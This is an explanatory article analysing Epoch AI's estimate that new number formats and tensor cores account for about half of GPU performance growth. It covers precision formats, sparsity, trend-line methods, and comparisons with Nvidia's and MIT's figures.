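# Epoch AI's estimates of how much GPU performance growth comes from lower numerical precision

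## Number formats, tensor cores and what a chip's speed figure means

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers. GPUs (graphics processing units, originally built to draw images on a screen) do this work, as do processors that companies such as Google and Amazon design for AI alone. These chips have become much faster since the early 2010s, partly because they hold more transistors and partly because they compute with shorter numbers, of 16, 8 or 4 bits instead of the once-standard 32.

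Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, estimates that new number formats and tensor cores, which are circuits that only multiply matrices, account for about half of the improvement in GPU performance since they were introduced. The estimate is based on data like that in Epoch's hardware dataset, which now covers more than 180 AI chips.

### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. As Patel (2024), in *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles*, explains, it has one sign bit, some exponent bits that set its size and some mantissa bits that set its digits. Its value is

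± 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − bias)

where the bias is a constant (127 in FP32, the 32-bit format) that makes room for negative exponents. More exponent bits widen the range of sizes; more mantissa bits make the steps between neighbouring values finer.

In this notation, 0.1 is 1.6 × 2^−4. FP32 has 23 mantissa bits, which give it about 8.4 million values between 1 and 2, so one of them is extremely close to 1.6. An 8-bit format with three mantissa bits has only eight, from 1 to 1.875 in steps of 0.125. The nearest to 1.6 is 1.625, so the chip stores 0.1 as 0.1015625, an error of 1.6%. The last column below shows the value the chip holds if it stores 0.1 directly in each common format.

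| Format | Bits | Sign / exponent / mantissa | 0.1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 0.1000000015 |
| TF32 | 19 | 1 / 8 / 10 | 0.099976 |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 0.099976 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 0.100098 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 1 / 4 / 3 | 0.101563 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 1 / 5 / 2 | 0.09375 |
| FP4 | 4 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 0 |
| INT8 | 8 | whole numbers from −128 to 127 | 0 |

Nvidia's tensor cores use the company's own TF32 format in place of FP32. FP16 and BF16 divide the same 16 bits differently. FP16 has finer steps but can't represent numbers above 65,504. BF16 keeps the full range of FP32 by using three fewer mantissa bits than FP16. Range has turned out to matter more than precision in training. Patel and Chen (2025), in *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution*, call BF16 the de facto standard among 16-bit formats, partly because it doesn't need the rescaling step that FP16 training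 does.

An argument for FP8 over INT8 is that floating-point values are closer together near zero, where most of a neural network's weights lie, while INT8 values are evenly spaced. However, Patel cites estimates that an FP8 multiply-and-add circuit takes 40% to 50% more silicon than an INT8 one.

The 4-bit format FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so 0.1 rounds to 0. Developers work around this by giving each block of neighbouring numbers a shared scale factor. With a factor of 0.025, the chip can store 0.1 exactly, as 4. But 0.12 would need 4.8, which rounds to 4, so 0.12 and 0.1 are stored as the same value.

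### Why shorter numbers run faster

A multiplier circuit works roughly like school long multiplication. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² small steps, as IBM Research's *How low-precision computing boosts efficiency* also notes. In floating point, only the mantissas are multiplied, while the exponents are added. An FP32 mantissa has 24 bits, including the implicit leading 1, so multiplying two of them takes 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. FP16 takes 11 × 11 = 121, and FP8 with three stored mantissa bits takes 4 × 4 = 16. Smaller multipliers use less area and energy, so a designer can fit more of them on the same chip.

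Shorter numbers are also faster to move. An FP16 value takes half the memory of an FP32 value, so the same wires carry twice as many per second. A language model may have tens or hundreds of gigabytes of weights, and the chip has to move them from memory to the cores for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, doubling about every 4 years on AI chips against every 2.3 years for arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

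Halving the bits usually makes a chip about twice as fast, rather than four times as fast as the n² argument suggests. Epoch's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives this doubling as a rough rule. One reason the gain is smaller is that the chip must add up the products as well as compute them. Floating-point addition takes several steps (the circuit has to align the two numbers, add them, shift the result back into standard form and round it), and Patel points out that at 8 bits and below the adder accounts for a growing share of the cost.

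Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip from 2020, fits the rule well. Epoch's entry lists tensor-core speeds of about 160 trillion operations per second in TF32, 310 trillion in FP16 or BF16, and 620 trillion in INT8. TF32 has only 19 bits, but the A100 keeps each TF32 value in a 32-bit slot, twice the size of an FP16 value. TF32 and FP16 have equally long mantissas, so their multipliers should be of similar size, yet FP16 runs twice as fast. That suggests the amount of data per number matters more here than the size of the multiplier.

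Exceptions occur because a format's speed depends on the circuits the designer builds for it. The ordinary cores of the same A100 run FP16 four times as fast as FP32. On Blackwell Ultra, a 2025 Nvidia chip, the INT8 speed in Epoch's data is 160 trillion operations per second, far below the 2,500 trillion for 16-bit numbers on tensor cores.

### What a tensor core does

An ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total once per clock cycle. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices and adding a third takes four of these multiply-adds for each of the 16 entries in the result, or 64 in total, so a single ordinary core needs 64 cycles.

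Nvidia introduced its first tensor core in 2017 with the V100 chip, and describes it in *The World's Most Advanced Data Center GPU*. The unit computes D = A×B + C, where each letter is a 4×4 matrix and the entries of A and B are FP16 numbers. It forms the 64 products in parallel and adds the four that belong to each entry to the matching entry of C, which amounts to 64 multiply-adds per cycle. The matrices in an AI model have thousands of rows and columns, so software cuts them into small tiles and feeds these through the unit one after another.

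Only the inputs use the shorter formats. The running totals can stay in FP32, because a total may collect thousands of small products, and in a coarse format each new product could be too small to change it. Designers save bits on the totals too. Patel and Chen report that Nvidia's Hopper chips, which officially add up FP8 products in FP32, actually use a 22-bit path.

The V100 has 80 identical blocks of circuitry, each with 64 ordinary FP32 cores and eight tensor cores. In each cycle, a block can do 64 multiply-adds on its ordinary cores and 512 on its tensor cores. Nvidia rates the whole chip at 15.7 trillion operations per second in FP32 and 125 trillion on the tensor cores, which is also a factor of about eight. Part of that factor comes from the tensor cores' 16-bit inputs, and separating this from the effect of their design requires data from more than one chip.

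A tensor core would help even if the numbers stayed the same length. According to Patel and Chen, a GPU uses about 30 picojoules of energy to issue an instruction and only 1.5 to do a simple 16-bit multiply-add. If one instruction using the same 30 picojoules covers 64 multiply-adds, the overhead drops to about half a picojoule each, and the designer can use the saved energy for more arithmetic. A tensor core also has to fetch fewer numbers. Sixty-four separate multiply-adds need 128 input numbers, but the matrices A and B together contain only 32, and a tensor core uses each of them four times.

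Neale and Brown (2026), in *Investigating ET-SoC-1 Vector and Parallel Performance with sGEMM*, compared two ways of multiplying FP32 matrices on a chip with 1,024 small cores. Each core can use either ordinary vector instructions or a tensor unit that drives the same arithmetic circuits, so both methods have the same precision, number of multipliers and theoretical limit of 9.83 trillion operations per second. On 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, the vector method reached 0.78 trillion and the tensor method 2.68 trillion, or 3.44 times as much. Neale and Brown attribute the whole difference to better delivery of data and fewer instructions. The 3.44 ratio is not a reliable guide to Nvidia's GPUs, because this is an unusual chip and the vector program ran at only 8% of the limit, which left a lot of room for improvement. A specification sheet would not show the gain, since both methods have the same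 peak.

*Mass Matrix Assembly on Tensor Cores for Implicit Particle-In-Cell Methods* (2026) lists AMD's matrix cores, Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions and Google's TPUs among the equivalents of Nvidia's tensor cores.

### Peak throughput and useful work

The speed on a specification sheet is a calculated peak, and each number format has its own. The V100 has 640 tensor cores, each of which can do 64 multiply-adds per cycle. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so at 1.53 billion cycles per second the peak is about 125 trillion operations per second. This calculation assumes that the chip runs at its boost clock, a raised speed, and that every tensor core is busy in every cycle.

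Since the A100, Nvidia has also advertised a figure twice as high for many formats. It applies only to matrices in which at least two values in every group of four neighbours are zero (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The hardware then skips the zeros. Model weights do not normally have this pattern, called structured sparsity, so developers have to force them into it. Mixing the two kinds of figure distorts a trend by a factor of two. Bill Dally of Nvidia listed the H100, the company's 2022 chip, at 4,000 trillion INT8 operations per second in a chart of a thousandfold gain over ten years. That figure assumes sparsity, and the chip's speed without it is 2,000 trillion. Epoch's 2023 article uses the figures for dense matrices, which don't have the enforced zeros.

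Real workloads don't reach even the dense peak. According to Epoch's article, training runs typically achieve 20% to 70% of it, depending on the size of the model and how developers spread it over many chips. Cores have to wait for data from memory or from other chips, and power can also limit speed. Patel notes that the H100 hits its power limit before it reaches its theoretical 2,000 trillion operations per second. SeRC's *Are NVIDIA Tensor cores good for HPC?* tested the V100's tensor cores on matrix multiplication alone, which is about the easiest test there is, and measured at most 83 trillion operations per second out of a theoretical 125 trillion.

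So doubling a chip's peak speed need not double useful training compute, the arithmetic that goes into improving a model. Some steps have to stay in a longer format. Patel's example is the weight update, which is so small next to the weight that coarse rounding would erase it. Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, 80 of them spent on matrix multiplications that can switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. At twice the speed, those multiplications take 40 hours and the other steps still take 20, so the run takes 60 hours and is 1.67 times as fast. Epoch uses peak figures because they are available for most chips and provide a common basis for comparison, and it describes them as an upper bound.

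### Doubling time and log share

Chip performance grows exponentially, so researchers usually describe its pace by how many years it takes to double. At a growth rate of g per year, this doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). Epoch finds that 16-bit performance without tensor cores has grown by 36% a year, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.307, or about 2.3 years.

Dividing the credit for such growth among several causes requires logarithms, because the effects of the causes multiply. Suppose chips became 100 times as fast, and shorter numbers alone made them 10 times as fast. Everything else must then have supplied another factor of 10. The two contributions are equal, so each should get half the credit, whereas dividing 10 by 100 would give shorter numbers only a tenth. The log share of a cause is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the total factor. For shorter numbers,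 this is log 10 / log 100 = 1/2. The log shares of all the causes add up to one.

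## How Epoch measures the gain over 32-bit arithmetic

In 2022, Epoch AI's first large study of GPU progress collected prices and speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It found that operations per second had doubled every 2.3 years, and operations per second per dollar about every 2.5 years. Both figures are for 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), so they exclude the gain from lower precision.

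The researchers had both a price and a 16-bit (FP16) speed for 91 of the GPUs. For these, FP16 operations per dollar doubled every 2.3 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 3.6 years. This was not significantly different from the FP32 result, so they kept to FP32, for which they had the most data. But the test compared only the slopes of the two trend lines. If 16-bit arithmetic made every chip ten times as fast, and both formats then improved at the same pace, the FP16 line would be ten times higher than the FP32 line but have the same slope, so the test would not detect the gain.

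One of the study's authors later wrote that FP32 was the wrong thing to look at in modern machine learning, because FP32 figures leave out tensor cores and lower precision. The FP32 trend had persuaded this author that computing power was growing more slowly than people thought, but the author now thinks effective growth is probably faster than Moore's law, which the study took to mean a doubling every two years.

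### Comparing each chip with itself

Epoch AI's November 2023 follow-up used one dataset of 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023 and another of 1,948 general GPUs from 2006 to 2021. It again found that FP32 throughput doubles every 2.3 years. AI chips and general GPUs improved at almost the same rate, although the AI chips were consistently among the fastest available.

To measure the gain from other formats, the study divided each chip's peak throughput in a format by the same chip's FP32 throughput. A chip's size, age and manufacturing process affect both numbers, so dividing one by the other removes most of their influence. The table below shows the average ratios, along with the ratios for Nvidia's H100. The third column shows how many years FP32 throughput would take to grow by the same factor as each average, calculated as 2.3 × log₂(ratio).

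| Format | Average ratio to FP32 | Equivalent years of FP32 progress | H100's ratio to FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 5x | 5.3 | 7x |
| Tensor-FP16 | 8x | 6.9 | 15x |
| INT8 | 13x | 8.5 | 30x |
| INT4 | 18x | 9.6 | not given |

Epoch equates the gain to "3-9 years" of FP32 progress, while the published ratios imply about 5 to 10 years. The upper end of Epoch's range roughly fits the INT8 ratio, but the lower end is hard to explain, because three years of FP32 progress is a factor of only 2.5, half the smallest ratio in the study.

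These averages come from only seven data points for TF32, eight for tensor-FP16 and ten for INT8, too few for Epoch to estimate growth rates for these formats. Epoch also left out chips that were no faster in a lower-precision format than in a higher one, reasoning that they had no dedicated support for it. So the 8x is an average over chips built to run 16-bit numbers fast, and the average over all AI chips of the period would be lower.

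Epoch's summary puts the speedup from tensor-FP16 at "roughly 10x", but the body and conclusion of the article put it at 8x, and the conclusion calls the estimate "very speculative". The difference between the two figures is less than a year of FP32 progress.

### The gap between trend lines

The claim that new formats and tensor cores account for about half of performance growth comes from a later data insight, a short article built around one chart. By then Epoch had data on many more chips. The article's table has more than 120 entries for FP32, 59 for tensor-FP16 and 68 for INT8, enough to fit a trend line to each format.

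Epoch AI runs a separate regression for each format, of the form

log(throughput) = a + b × release date

where b is the growth rate and a sets the height of the line. It then compares the average height of each line with that of the FP32 line, over the years that the shorter of the two series covers. These periods typically begin around 2016. A difference in logarithms is a ratio of speeds, so if the tensor-FP16 line lies on average 1.04 units higher on a base-10 scale, tensor-FP16 is 10^1.04, or 11 times, as fast. The gaps Epoch reports are about 6x for TF32, 11x for tensor-FP16 and 13x for INT8.

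Unlike the within-chip ratio, this method can use chips that have no FP32 figure. These make up 12 of the 59 tensor-FP16 entries, including Amazon's Trainium2 and most of Google's TPUs. But the two lines describe different sets of chips. The FP32 series includes workstation cards such as the RTX A4000, which have no tensor-FP16 entry and are slower than a data-center chip in any format. If the tensor-FP16 series contains more big chips, its line will be higher partly for that reason.

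This makes little difference. Forty-seven chips in Epoch's table have both an FP32 and a tensor-FP16 figure. On these chips, tensor-FP16 is about 10 times as fast as FP32 (geometric mean), close to the 11x gap between the trends. The ratio varies widely between chips, though. Tensor-FP16 is only twice as fast as FP32 on Nvidia's L20 and L40, but about 120 times as fast on Intel's Gaudi 3, which has very little ordinary FP32 hardware.

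### Where "about half" comes from

Epoch doesn't show the calculation behind "about half". The following reconstruction reproduces it, but Epoch may have done it differently.

The new formats appeared around 2016 or 2017, about eight years before the middle of the 2020s. At a doubling time of 2.3 years, FP32 throughput grows over eight years by a factor of 2^(8/2.3), or about 11. The gap between the tensor-FP16 and FP32 trends is also about 11x. Moving from FP32 on a chip from the start of the period to tensor-FP16 on one from the end therefore increased throughput by a factor of about 11 × 11 = 121. On a log scale, the change of format and the growth in FP32 throughput each account for half of that gain. The format's share is 52% with INT8 and 43% with TF32.

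The result depends heavily on the eight years. Epoch assumes that the trend lines are close to parallel, and parallel lines mean that the switch to a new format multiplies performance once, by a fixed factor, and then adds nothing to the growth rate. The FP32 trend, on the other hand, adds more every year. For a one-time gain of G and a period of t years, the log share of the gain is

share = ln G / (ln G + t × ln 2 / 2.3)

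With G = 11, the share is 67% over four years, 50% over eight, 40% over twelve and 28% over twenty. Comparing a V100 with an H100 using tensor-FP16 figures for both shows no contribution from the switch, because it had already happened on the V100. "About half" therefore applies only to the first eight years or so after the formats appeared, and the share shrinks over longer periods unless new formats bring further jumps in performance.

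### Are the lines parallel, and are the chips typical?

The trends have not been close to parallel for Nvidia's leading data-center chips, although Epoch says they have been so far and may be right about the dataset as a whole. The figures below are from Epoch's table, in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Year | FP32 | Tensor-FP16 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 120 | 8x |
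| A100 | 2020 | 19 | 310 | 16x |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 15x |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 | 31x |

Between 2017 and 2025, FP32 throughput on these chips rose fivefold and tensor-FP16 throughput rose about twentyfold. The gain over FP32 kept growing after 2017 because Nvidia devoted more of each new chip to tensor cores. Cheaper chips such as the L4 and L20, whose tensor-FP16 throughput is only 2 to 4 times their FP32 throughput, lower the recent average and make the overall trends look more parallel.

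Nvidia's P100 of 2016, the last of its leading data-center chips without tensor cores, does about 11 trillion FP32 operations per second. Blackwell Ultra's tensor-FP16 throughput is about 230 times that. This gain is the product of a 7-fold increase in FP32 throughput and the 31-fold ratio of tensor-FP16 to FP32 throughput on Blackwell Ultra. Measured from the P100, the formats and tensor cores therefore account for 63% of the gain on a log scale, rather than half.

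Epoch acknowledges that its second assumption, that the chips in the dataset are representative of those used for machine learning, is imperfect because a few leading chips handle much of the machine learning work. According to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, the database includes chips that developers used to train notable models, plus others clearly made for that purpose. Each entry counts once in the regression, however many units the maker sold. The tensor-FP16 series has ten versions of the V100, two of the H100 and one Trainium2. A trend weighted by sales would better measure how much faster AI companies' hardware has become, and it would give more influence to the leading chips, which have larger ratios.

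### The H100's 59x

In the data insight, Epoch cites the H100 as a chip that gains more than average, and says it is 59 times as fast in INT8 as in FP32. But the table in the same article lists 2,000 trillion operations per second for INT8 and 67 trillion for FP32, a ratio of 30, the same as in the 2023 study.

The sparsity figure accounts for the whole difference. Nvidia's product page lists the H100 SXM at 3,958 trillion INT8 operations per second and 67 trillion in FP32, a ratio of 59. The INT8 figure has an asterisk, which marks sparsity figures in an earlier datasheet for the chip (Nvidia, 2024). The dense peak is half the INT8 figure, or 1,979 trillion, which Epoch's table rounds to 2,000.

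The FP32 figure has no sparse version, so the 59x ratio comes from dividing a sparse peak by a dense one. With dense peaks for both, the ratio is 30x. The mistake probably doesn't affect the 13x average, because the table uses dense INT8 figures for both the H100 and the A100.

### No series for FP8 or FP4

Epoch's comparison covers FP32, TF32, tensor-FP16 and INT8. It has no trend line for FP8 or FP4, the formats that Nvidia's newest chips are built around. Epoch's database has no separate column for either format and records speeds in FP64, FP32, FP16, TF32, tensor-FP16, INT16, INT8 and INT4.

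For several years this hardly mattered, because INT8 could stand in for FP8. The two formats have the same peak throughput on the H100, but not on Blackwell Ultra. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, Nvidia redesigned this chip's tensor cores for NVFP4, its own version of FP4, which raised performance in that format by up to 50% but lowered it in INT8 and FP64. This explains why Blackwell Ultra performs only 160 trillion INT8 operations per second, compared with 5,000 trillion on the previous generation's GB200.

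Nvidia publishes figures for a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, and dividing by 72 gives the speed of each. Most of the figures assume sparsity. The one for FP16, for example, comes to 5,000 trillion operations per second per chip, twice the dense value in Epoch's table. After halving, FP8 runs at about 5,000 trillion operations per second. For FP4 Nvidia gives a dense figure directly, which comes to 15,000 trillion. Compared with the chip's 80 trillion in FP32, the ratios are:

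| Format on Blackwell Ultra | Ratio to FP32 |
|---|---|
| INT8 | 2x |
| Tensor-FP16 | 31x |
| FP8 | about 60x |
| FP4 | about 190x |

Blackwell Ultra gains twice as much from 8-bit numbers as the H100 does, but the INT8 series suggests it gains almost nothing. One such chip among 68 lowers the average of the INT8 line by only about 5%, so the 13x estimate still holds. But if more designers drop fast INT8 arithmetic, the line will bend downward while 8-bit performance keeps rising, and only an FP8 series would show that rise.

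In other work, Epoch has moved away from tracking single formats. Its newer estimate of performance per dollar, published with sales data through 2025, uses Total Processing Performance. This metric multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so the gain from halving the bits cancels out.

### Three growth rates

Epoch has published several differing figures for how fast chips improve apart from the new formats. When it introduced its hardware database, it wrote that raw operations per second had increased by around 20% a year, with tensor cores and reduced precision providing further improvements. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) puts the growth in FP16 throughput at 36% a year and describes the FP32 trend as similar.

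Growth of 20% a year means a doubling every 3.8 years, against 2.3 years at 36%. Both rates seem to describe improvement in a fixed format without tensor cores. The 20% rate conflicts with the FP32 doubling time of 2.3 years that Epoch found in both 2022 and 2023, and the database announcement doesn't specify which format, chips or years it refers to, so the 36% rate has much better support.

The choice affects the estimate of "about half". At 20% a year, eight years of ordinary progress multiply performance by 4.3 instead of 11, so an 11x gain from formats and tensor cores would account for 62% of the total.

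The 36% figure is also flawed, because it includes part of the gain from tensor cores. Epoch defines its FP16 column as performance without tensor cores, yet it lists the same figure under FP16 and tensor-FP16 for eight chips, including Nvidia's B200 and Blackwell Ultra and AMD's MI300X. In the FP16 series, the B200 is about 17 times as fast as the H100 SXM, although its FP32 throughput is slightly lower. The 2022 study, whose data end before most of these chips, found that raw FP16 throughput doubled only every 2.9 years, but its confidence interval of 1.9 to 5.8 years is too wide to show how large the effect is. The FP32 trend doesn't have this problem and gives almost the same rate, about 35% a year, so it is the safer baseline.

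In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a third rate in its overview of AI chips, saying that "raw machine learning performance per chip" has grown by roughly 1.6x a year since 2015, doubling every 1.5 years. Despite the word "raw", this rate most likely includes the new formats. The ML OP/s field in Epoch's database gives a chip's maximum performance in any format of 8 bits or more. For a chip without fast low-precision support, this can be its FP32 speed, while for an A100 it is the INT8 speed on tensor cores.

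If that is what the 1.6x measures, it gives another estimate of the share. In natural logarithms, growth of 60% a year is 0.47 and growth of 36% is 0.31. The difference of 0.16, about a third of the total, would come from formats and tensor cores. This is less than half, partly because the period is longer than eight years. The series also starts from a higher base, since Google's first TPU already ran INT8 at 92 trillion operations per second in 2015, which makes the later growth look smaller.

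## How much of the gain is due to shorter numbers

Epoch AI hasn't published a split of its "about half" between number formats and tensor cores.

In its 2023 study, Epoch AI cautioned that low-precision arithmetic ran faster partly for reasons other than using fewer bits. Chips had also gained instructions for matrix multiplication and circuits that compress data, and Nvidia had removed from the A100 some of the buffers that earlier matrix hardware used to hold data. These changes reduce the memory that data and instructions take up, which leaves room for more arithmetic in the same chip area. Epoch AI added that Nvidia had probably optimized the H100 for the new low-precision formats, which would raise their speed relative to FP32 on that chip even if shorter numbers had no advantage of their own.

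### Two ways to split the A100's gain

The A100 runs FP32 at 19.5 trillion operations per second and tensor-FP16 at 312 trillion, 16 times as fast. Epoch AI's table, which rounds these figures, also lists two speeds in between, and either can be used to split the 16-fold gain.

The A100's ordinary cores perform 78 trillion FP16 operations per second. Switching from FP32 to FP16 on these cores therefore gives a 4x speedup, and moving the FP16 work to the tensor cores gives another 4x. On a log scale, shorter numbers account for half of the combined 16x gain (log 4 / log 16).

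TF32 runs at 156 trillion operations per second on the tensor cores. Moving from FP32 on ordinary cores to TF32 on tensor cores gives an 8x speedup, and moving from TF32 to FP16 gives another 2x. If only the second step is credited to shorter numbers, they account for a quarter of the total 16x gain on a log scale (log 2 / log 16).

Both calculations are correct. They differ because FP16 brings a 4x gain on the ordinary cores but only 2x on the tensor cores, so the share credited to shorter numbers depends on which change is counted first. The 4x figure is a better estimate of what shorter numbers would have achieved if Nvidia had never built tensor cores, while the 2x figure better estimates what they add on a chip that already has them. Averaging the two orders attributes 37.5% of the gain to shorter numbers, though averaging is only a convention.

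The split via TF32 probably understates the gain from shorter numbers, because TF32 is itself shorter than FP32, so part of the 8x step from FP32 to TF32 comes from cutting bits. The A100's specifications don't show how large that part is, because its tensor cores don't multiply full FP32 numbers.

The share of the gain due to shorter numbers differs for other chips in Epoch's table. Speeds below are in trillions of operations per second, and the last two columns show that share, measured on a log scale.

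| Chip | FP32 | FP16 | TF32 | Tensor-FP16 | Share via FP16 | Share via TF32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 19.5 | 78 | 156 | 312 | 50% | 25% |
| H100 SXM | 67 | 130 | 490 | 990 | 25% | 26% |
| RTX 4090 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 330 | 0% | 100% |

On the H100, FP16 roughly doubles the speed on either kind of core, so the order hardly matters and shorter numbers get about a quarter. (Epoch's entry for the PCIe version of the H100 implies a 4x gain on the ordinary cores. Both versions use the same chip design, so one of the entries is probably wrong.)

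The RTX 4090, a gaming card, is the extreme case. Its ordinary cores are no faster in FP16 than in FP32, and its tensor cores in TF32 are no faster than its ordinary cores in FP32. The card is 4x faster only when it uses tensor cores and 16-bit numbers together, so there is no meaningful way to divide the gain between the two.

Circuit sizes roughly support the same range of 2x to 4x. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) lists the areas of single arithmetic units on an older manufacturing process. An FP32 multiplier and adder together take about 11,900 square micrometres and an FP16 pair takes 3,000, so about four times as many FP16 pairs fit in the same area. If the adder stays in FP32, as it can in a tensor core, the pair takes about 5,800 and only twice as many fit. These areas leave out wiring, registers and memory.

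At 16 bits, shorter numbers probably account for a quarter to half of the combined gain on data-center chips. If the combined gain is half of all performance growth, shorter numbers alone account for about an eighth to a quarter of that growth.

Shorter numbers account for a larger share of the gain at 8 bits. The A100 runs INT8 at 624 trillion operations per second, 32 times its FP32 speed. That is a gain of five doublings, and shorter numbers account for two or three of them, or 40% to 60%. If the combined share is "about half", shorter numbers account for 20% to 30% of all growth.

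### Nvidia's breakdown of its thousandfold gain

Nvidia has published its own breakdown of GPU performance growth. Dally, the company's chief scientist, compared the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second in FP32, with the H100, at 4,000 trillion in INT8 with sparsity. He divided the thousandfold gain into four factors, and the table adds each factor's share of the gain on a log scale.

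| Source of the gain | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Number representation | 16x | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 37% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2x | 10% |

"Complex instructions" are mainly those that run the tensor cores. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's account of the talk, Merritt calls the sixteenfold gain from simpler numbers the largest of all. Merritt also credits the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* with naming "Huang's law" after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

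Without sparsity, the gain is about 500x, and Dally's factors for numbers and instructions make up 85% of it on a log scale. Epoch's method gives a much lower share for the same two chips. FP32 throughput rose 17x, from 3.94 trillion to 67 trillion operations per second, and the H100's dense INT8 speed is 30 times its FP32 speed. Multiplying the two factors again gives about 500x, but the 30x from formats and tensor cores makes up only 55% of it on a log scale.

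The 17x is hard to reconcile with Dally's breakdown. Shorter numbers and tensor cores can't speed up ordinary FP32 arithmetic, and the only other factor he lists, apart from sparsity, is 2.5x for the manufacturing process. He doesn't list larger chips, higher power or faster clocks, so some of the growth from these is probably included in his factors for numbers and instructions.

The 16x for number representation also looks too high as a measure of speed. In Epoch's data, going from FP32 to 8 bits increases speed by about 4x on the H100 and between 4x and 8x on the A100, excluding the effect of tensor cores. The rule for multiplier size would give 16x for cutting 32 bits to 8, since (32/8)² = 16. Dally may have used that rule, but his slides don't include the calculation.

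Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT object to Huang's law because it mixes precisions and rests on only five GPUs or chip generations. The 2024 version runs from the P100, which performs 19 trillion operations per second in FP16, to the B200, a Blackwell chip that performs 20,000 trillion in FP4 with sparsity. The MIT group considers the resulting gain of about 1,050x in eight years, or 138% a year, an overestimate of GPU progress.

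Sparsity accounts for a factor of 2, and going from 16 to 4 bits accounts for a factor of 4 if each halving doubles the speed. Dividing out both factors leaves a gain of about 130x at constant precision, most of it from tensor cores and bigger, better chips. On a log scale, shorter numbers account for only 20% of the total gain, partly because the comparison starts at 16 bits.

Dally has since extended the comparison to 12 years, from FP32 to NVFP4, and puts the gain at 5,000x, according to a summary of a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). Dividing the B200's 20,000 trillion operations per second by the K20X's 3.94 trillion gives about the same figure, so the 5,000x probably includes sparsity as well.

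### One growth trend or several

In January 2026, Del Sozzo and colleagues published their own growth rates for 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from the mid-2000s to 2025. They tracked 16-bit and 32-bit speeds separately, and in each series used the speed of a chip's tensor cores or ordinary cores, whichever was faster. They counted TF32 as 32-bit. Chips older than the P100 had no FP16 hardware, so they used the FP32 speeds of those chips in both series.

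They found that 16-bit performance grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, and 32-bit performance by 51%, doubling every 1.67 years. They list Epoch's estimates as 36% and 28%, respectively. They write that earlier 16-bit estimates were 26 to 37 percentage points too low compared with theirs. The 26 points are the difference between 62% and 36%. The 37 points seem to come from comparing Epoch's 36% with their 73% rate, which includes sparsity, so 26 is the fairer figure.

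The MIT group gives two reasons for the gap. Epoch's dataset includes many rarely used chips, which count as much in the trend as the dominant ones. Epoch also fits separate trends to tensor and ordinary performance, but the group argues that they belong together because both kinds of core compete for space on the chip. Nvidia can shrink one to make room for the other, as it did when it cut back the 64-bit cores on Blackwell Ultra.

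Epoch includes less widely used machine learning hardware because it believes this gives a better estimate of the trend. It also avoids pooling the number formats into a single trend, which would show faster growth but not how much of it came from the new formats.

Separate trends for tensor and ordinary cores probably explain most of the disagreement. Epoch's own figure of roughly 1.6x a year per chip, which most likely also pools the two kinds of core, is almost the same as the MIT group's 62%, even though it covers chips from many makers. The comparison is rough because the periods and formats differ, but it suggests that including rarely used chips matters much less than pooling the cores.

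Both pooled rates imply that formats and tensor cores supply somewhat less than "about half" of the growth. If FP32 throughput grows by 35% a year and supplies only half of the growth, the total has to be 1.35 × 1.35, or about 1.8x a year. The MIT group's rate of 62% a year leaves 38% of the growth for formats and tensor cores, and Epoch's 1.6x leaves about a third. Part of the shortfall is due to the longer periods that the pooled rates cover. Over the decade from 2015 to 2025, for example, Epoch's 13x for INT8 would make up 46% of the growth rather than 52%.

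The MIT group's two rates also give a rough estimate for 16-bit numbers alone. The two series are identical until 2016, so the 16-bit series grows faster only because of changes after that year. In natural logarithms, the rates are 0.48 a year for the 16-bit series and 0.41 for the other, and the difference is about 14% of the 16-bit growth. This is near the low end of the range from the A100 and H100. The estimate has errors in both directions, because TF32 already benefits from shorter numbers, while only the 16-bit series benefited from tensor cores from 2017 to 2020.

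The competition for space also affects Epoch's baseline, the FP32 trend. If Nvidia had built no tensor cores, it could have used their area for more ordinary cores, and FP32 throughput would have grown faster. Part of the gap between the trends therefore reflects how Nvidia chose to use the silicon.

### Growth without the gain from fewer bits

Total Processing Performance (TPP), a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits, comes from the US rules on exporting AI chips. Epoch AI calculates it for every format a chip supports and keeps the highest result. For the H100, in trillions of bit-operations per second:

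- Tensor-FP16: 990 × 16 = 15,840
- INT8: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H100 is twice as fast in INT8, but its TPP is the same apart from rounding.

TPP still includes the gain from tensor cores. The A100 scores 19.5 × 32 = 624 in FP32 and 312 × 16 = 4,992 in tensor-FP16, so 8x of its 16x gain remains. In effect, using TPP attributes exactly 2x to each halving of the bits, which matches the 2x found by splitting the A100's gain at TF32.

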